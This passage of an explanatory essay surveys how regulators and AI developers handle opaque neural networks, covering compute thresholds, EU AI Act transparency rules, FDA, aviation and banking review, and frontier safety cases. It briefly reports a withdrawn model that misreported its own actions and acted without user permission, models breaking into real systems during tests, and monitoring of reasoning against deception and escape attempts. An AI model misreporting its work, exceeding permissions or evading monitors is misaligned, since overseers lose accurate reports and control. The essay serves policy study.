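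A compute threshold could give a developer more duties for training the more readable of two equally capable models. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which AuditBench planted hidden behaviours, took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it falls below the systemic-risk threshold. OpenAI's sparse models needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. If someone managed to build a sparse model as capable as Llama 3.3 70B at that ratio, and regulators counted every operation its chips performed, its training would take more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed every threshold in the table.

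This is a poor result only if people expect the thresholds to deal with opacity. Training compute is a better rough guide to which models are most capable than parameter count alone, because a smaller model trained on far more data may be more capable than a larger one. But it doesn't account for how long a model may work on a problem once it is in use, which mattered a great deal in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

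No country or state appears to have a law under which a system fails review for exceeding a set number of parameters. The EU treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and the American laws don't use parameter counts. Proposals for a hard ceiling, such as Yudkowsky's moratorium, would limit the computation used in training instead.

### Transparency and oversight in the AI Act

A different part of the AI Act deals with opacity directly. It covers systems that lawmakers consider high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants or assess people for credit. A network's size does not determine whether it falls into this category.

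Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how well it performs for particular groups of people. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must cover that too.

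Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its main limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The overseers also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

A developer could break Article 13 by selling a system whose output nobody can interpret, so opacity can in principle keep a product off the market. But "sufficiently transparent" has no fixed meaning. A hospital can know that a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk, and that the score is less reliable for children, without knowing how the network calculated the score. Whether that is enough will depend on technical standards and on how regulators and courts read the article. Article 14 also relies on overseers noticing faults, which the clinicians in Jabbour's trial mostly failed to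 do.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

### Software that clinicians can check

American law uses reviewability to decide whether some medical software needs a regulator at all. Since 2016, software that supports clinical decisions has been exempt from the FDA's rules on medical devices if it meets four conditions:

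1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

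Suppose two programs recommend antibiotics. One cites a published guideline and lists the test results that led it to choose a drug, so it can qualify for the exemption. The other uses a neural network and gives only the drug's name. It fails the fourth condition, so it is a medical device subject to the FDA's rules. Its developer may still be able to sell it after showing that it is safe and effective.

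The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software must still allow independent review. The agency expects developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how they tested it. Software for emergencies has trouble qualifying, because a doctor with only minutes to act can't check the reasoning.

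The exemption does not require anyone to read a network's parameters. It also doesn't distinguish between complexity and secrecy, since either can prevent a clinician from seeing the basis for a recommendation. Most of the devices on the FDA's AI list don't qualify, however readable they are, because they analyse images and so fail the first condition.

### What replaces code coverage in aviation

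Aviation regulators have had to change their review because one of their standard checks reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Engineers who write aircraft software must show that their tests have exercised its code. For the most critical functions, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This check works because somebody wrote each condition for a reason. For example, if a program shuts down a pump when the pressure is too high or a sensor is faulty, the tests must include a shutdown from each cause alone.

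The code that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and applies the function *f*. If the small digit reader from the first section uses ReLUs, a single picture of a 7 runs every line. It will activate some units and not others, so it probably also exercises both outcomes of the only decision in the code. The tester then has complete coverage but doesn't know how the network treats any other picture.

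The digit reader has 30 hidden units, so covering every combination of active and inactive units instead could take up to 2³⁰ pictures (about 1.07 billion), and someone would have to label each one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed rules for AI in November 2025, in a document called NPA 2025-07. The proposal builds on an earlier concept paper, in which EASA includes "limits to human comprehension" of machine learning among the main challenges. EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends the checks from the code to the data and the training. One of the paper's examples is a camera system that guides pilots to a runway. In outline, its developers would have to do the following:

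1. Define the conditions in which the network will work, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway. EASA calls this the operational design domain.
2. Show that the images are correctly labelled and represent those conditions, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
3. Record how they designed and trained the network, then measure how accurate and stable it is on images it has not seen.
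4. Install the network on the aircraft's computer and repeat the checks, because the conversion can change its outputs.
5. Watch for conditions outside the agreed domain once the system is in use.

The second step is stricter than counting images. Four kinds of weather, three of light and five of runway make 60 combinations. A set of 60,000 test images has an average of 1,000 for each, but it might contain none of a wet grass runway at dusk. Learning assurance should expose that gap. If the network then makes no mistakes on 1,000 suitable images of wet grass at dusk, the rule of three puts its error rate there below 0.3%. That result is useful, but it falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

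Besides learning assurance, EASA wants explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and separate ones for pilots. Where developers can't make the network's workings clear enough, they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example with a monitor or a backup system. A network could still have learned a misleading cue present in all the images, as the X-ray network did with the word "portable", and checking whether the images cover every condition would not reveal it.

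### Allowing banks to use less explainable models

Banking supervisors have openly discussed how much opacity they could accept in return for better performance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviews the guidelines that national authorities apply to banks' models. Few of these guidelines mention explainability, but many depend on it, because managers are supposed to understand a model well enough to challenge it and independent validators have to judge whether its design makes sense.

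The strictest rule found comes from the United Arab Emirates. Under the central bank's standards, a model from an outside supplier "must not be considered fit for purpose" if the bank using it does not fully understand it. This applies whether secrecy or complexity makes the model opaque. On a literal reading, a bank there could not rely on a supplier's large language model, since nobody fully understands one.

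Elsewhere, the guidelines usually have a bank rate each model by its complexity, the importance of its use and its possible effect on customers. Models with higher ratings get more frequent and intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that opaque models in important uses get the highest ratings, so banks face the strongest demand for explanation on the models they are least able to explain.

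They suggest that supervisors could waive part of the demand if the opaque model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and falls only a little short of the normal standard for explanation. The bank would also have to test repeatedly whether the model's outputs stay consistent, keep people involved, install automatic cut-offs for extreme situations and be ready to stop using the model quickly. The first condition brings the waiver close to Rudin's mandate, because a bank could not use the waiver where a readable model performed as well. The second is harder to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a large network falls short of the standard.

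Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. They would allow opaque models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard formula but $60 billion under its neural network. Basel III, the international standard, sets a floor at 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. If it has to hold capital worth 8% of that, it needs $5.8 billion instead of the $4.8 billion implied by the network's figure. A floor of 85% for opaque models would raise this to $6.8 billion. A floor limits the harm from a hidden fault even if no one finds it. If the network badly underestimates the risk of certain loans, an 85% floor still keeps the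 capital requirement no more than 15% below the standard one. This works because the harmful output is a single number, and supervisors can set a minimum for it.

Canada has adopted the graded approach without an explicit waiver. Its banking supervisor, OSFI, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. From 1 May 2027, banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions must rate the risk of their models, both AI and older kinds, and match validation, approval and monitoring to the rating. In the 2023 draft, OSFI expected validators to check that the people concerned could understand a model. E-23 does not set a level of opacity at which a model automatically fails.

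### Frontier developers' own rules

Developers of frontier models write most of their release rules themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. They mostly require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and to strengthen safeguards when a model has them. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In August 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

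Interpretability is now one kind of evidence in these decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, describes suppressing internal signals linked to recognising a test, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not require researchers to understand a set share of the network, or their tools to reach a set detection rate, before it released the model.

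The clearest refusal to release a model in 2026 came from tests of behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. OpenAI did not need to find the cause inside the network before deciding.

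No developer's published policy appears to bar a model because people tried and failed to inspect its internals. Google DeepMind's framework comes fairly close in one respect. It treats automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a possible safeguard against deception, but only while the model can't reason well enough to do harm without writing that reasoning down. Once a model can, the company says it would need other protections, which researchers are still working out.

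OpenAI has moved towards making inspection a condition of further development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development and that the company assesses monitorability before deployment. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits for all frontier developers. A developer whose model reached a capability threshold could go further only after showing sufficient safeguards, and the criteria at the first threshold would focus on monitorability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

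The company would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity measures capability more directly than training compute does, but scores are comparable only if developers test on the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

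The proposal would disqualify the most capable models for one kind of opacity. A developer that couldn't monitor its model well enough would have to stop at the threshold. But the monitors would look for unsafe behaviour in the model's reasoning and actions, so a model could pass even if nobody could read its parameters. OpenAI doesn't give a minimum score for monitorability or the perplexity at which the first limit would apply. It is also asking competitors to accept a standard it helped design, after a pause in September that it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. Those interests are a reason to want someone else to set the score and the perplexity limit, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

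### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for broader review in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under OpenAI's proposal, review would begin well before release, which makes sense after a year in which models broke into real systems during tests.

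A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each has evidence behind it. The claim that a model can't do serious harm during training might depend on two others:

- The model can't reach the internet. The evidence would be the design of the network and the results of attempts to break out.
- If the model tried, staff would notice in time to stop it. The evidence would be how often monitors detected attempts that researchers had staged.

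A reviewer can then see which claims opacity affects. Neither of these claims depends on understanding the parameters. If the developer added that the model would not want to escape, the reviewer could ask how the developer knows, and current inspection methods would provide only weak evidence. The developer would have to find better evidence or make the case without that claim.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. A weak safety case can also look convincing if its writers leave out the most important failure. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the case would reduce that risk. OpenAI has separately asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window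 is open. We need to act*).

### Whether graded rules let opacity through

Critics of graded review can point out that it rarely ends in refusal. A developer who can't explain a model produces more documents and sells it anyway. Since every leading language model is opaque, the extra steps become the ordinary procedure, and developers have little reason to build models that are easier to understand. Waivers might also spread, because once one bank gains an advantage from an opaque model, its competitors will want permission to use one too.

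Defenders reply that graded rules give developers a continuing reason to make models less opaque, since a more readable model costs less to get approved. A ban on all frontier models that nobody can inspect would set a standard that no developer can meet at present. It would stop those models, as some supporters of a ban want, but a developer who made a model somewhat easier to inspect would get no reward unless the model then passed.

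Whether this reply is right depends on the rule. The American rule for decision-support software offers a real reward, because a developer who lets clinicians check each recommendation can avoid device regulation altogether. A stricter floor for banks would have a similar effect. Suppose a readable model put the risk-weighted assets of the bank in the example above at $75 billion. Under the ordinary floor, the bank would need $6 billion of capital, $0.8 billion less than with the opaque network under the 85% floor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues did not propose the floor for this purpose. Their point about incentives is that an outright ban would discourage banks from using models that perform better.

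The compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York offer no such reward, because a developer's duties stay the same however readable the model becomes. Most frontier developers' policies don't offer one either. The critics are largely right about these thresholds and policies, although OpenAI's proposal would change that if other developers adopted it and set a minimum score that some models might fail.

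The size of the reward for building a readable model matters too. If extra review costs $3 million and developing a readable model costs $20 million, a company will pay for the review. Regulators could respond by making approvals of opaque models expire. A bank renewing its approval after three years would have to compare its network with the best readable model then available, and would lose the approval if the readable model performed as well.
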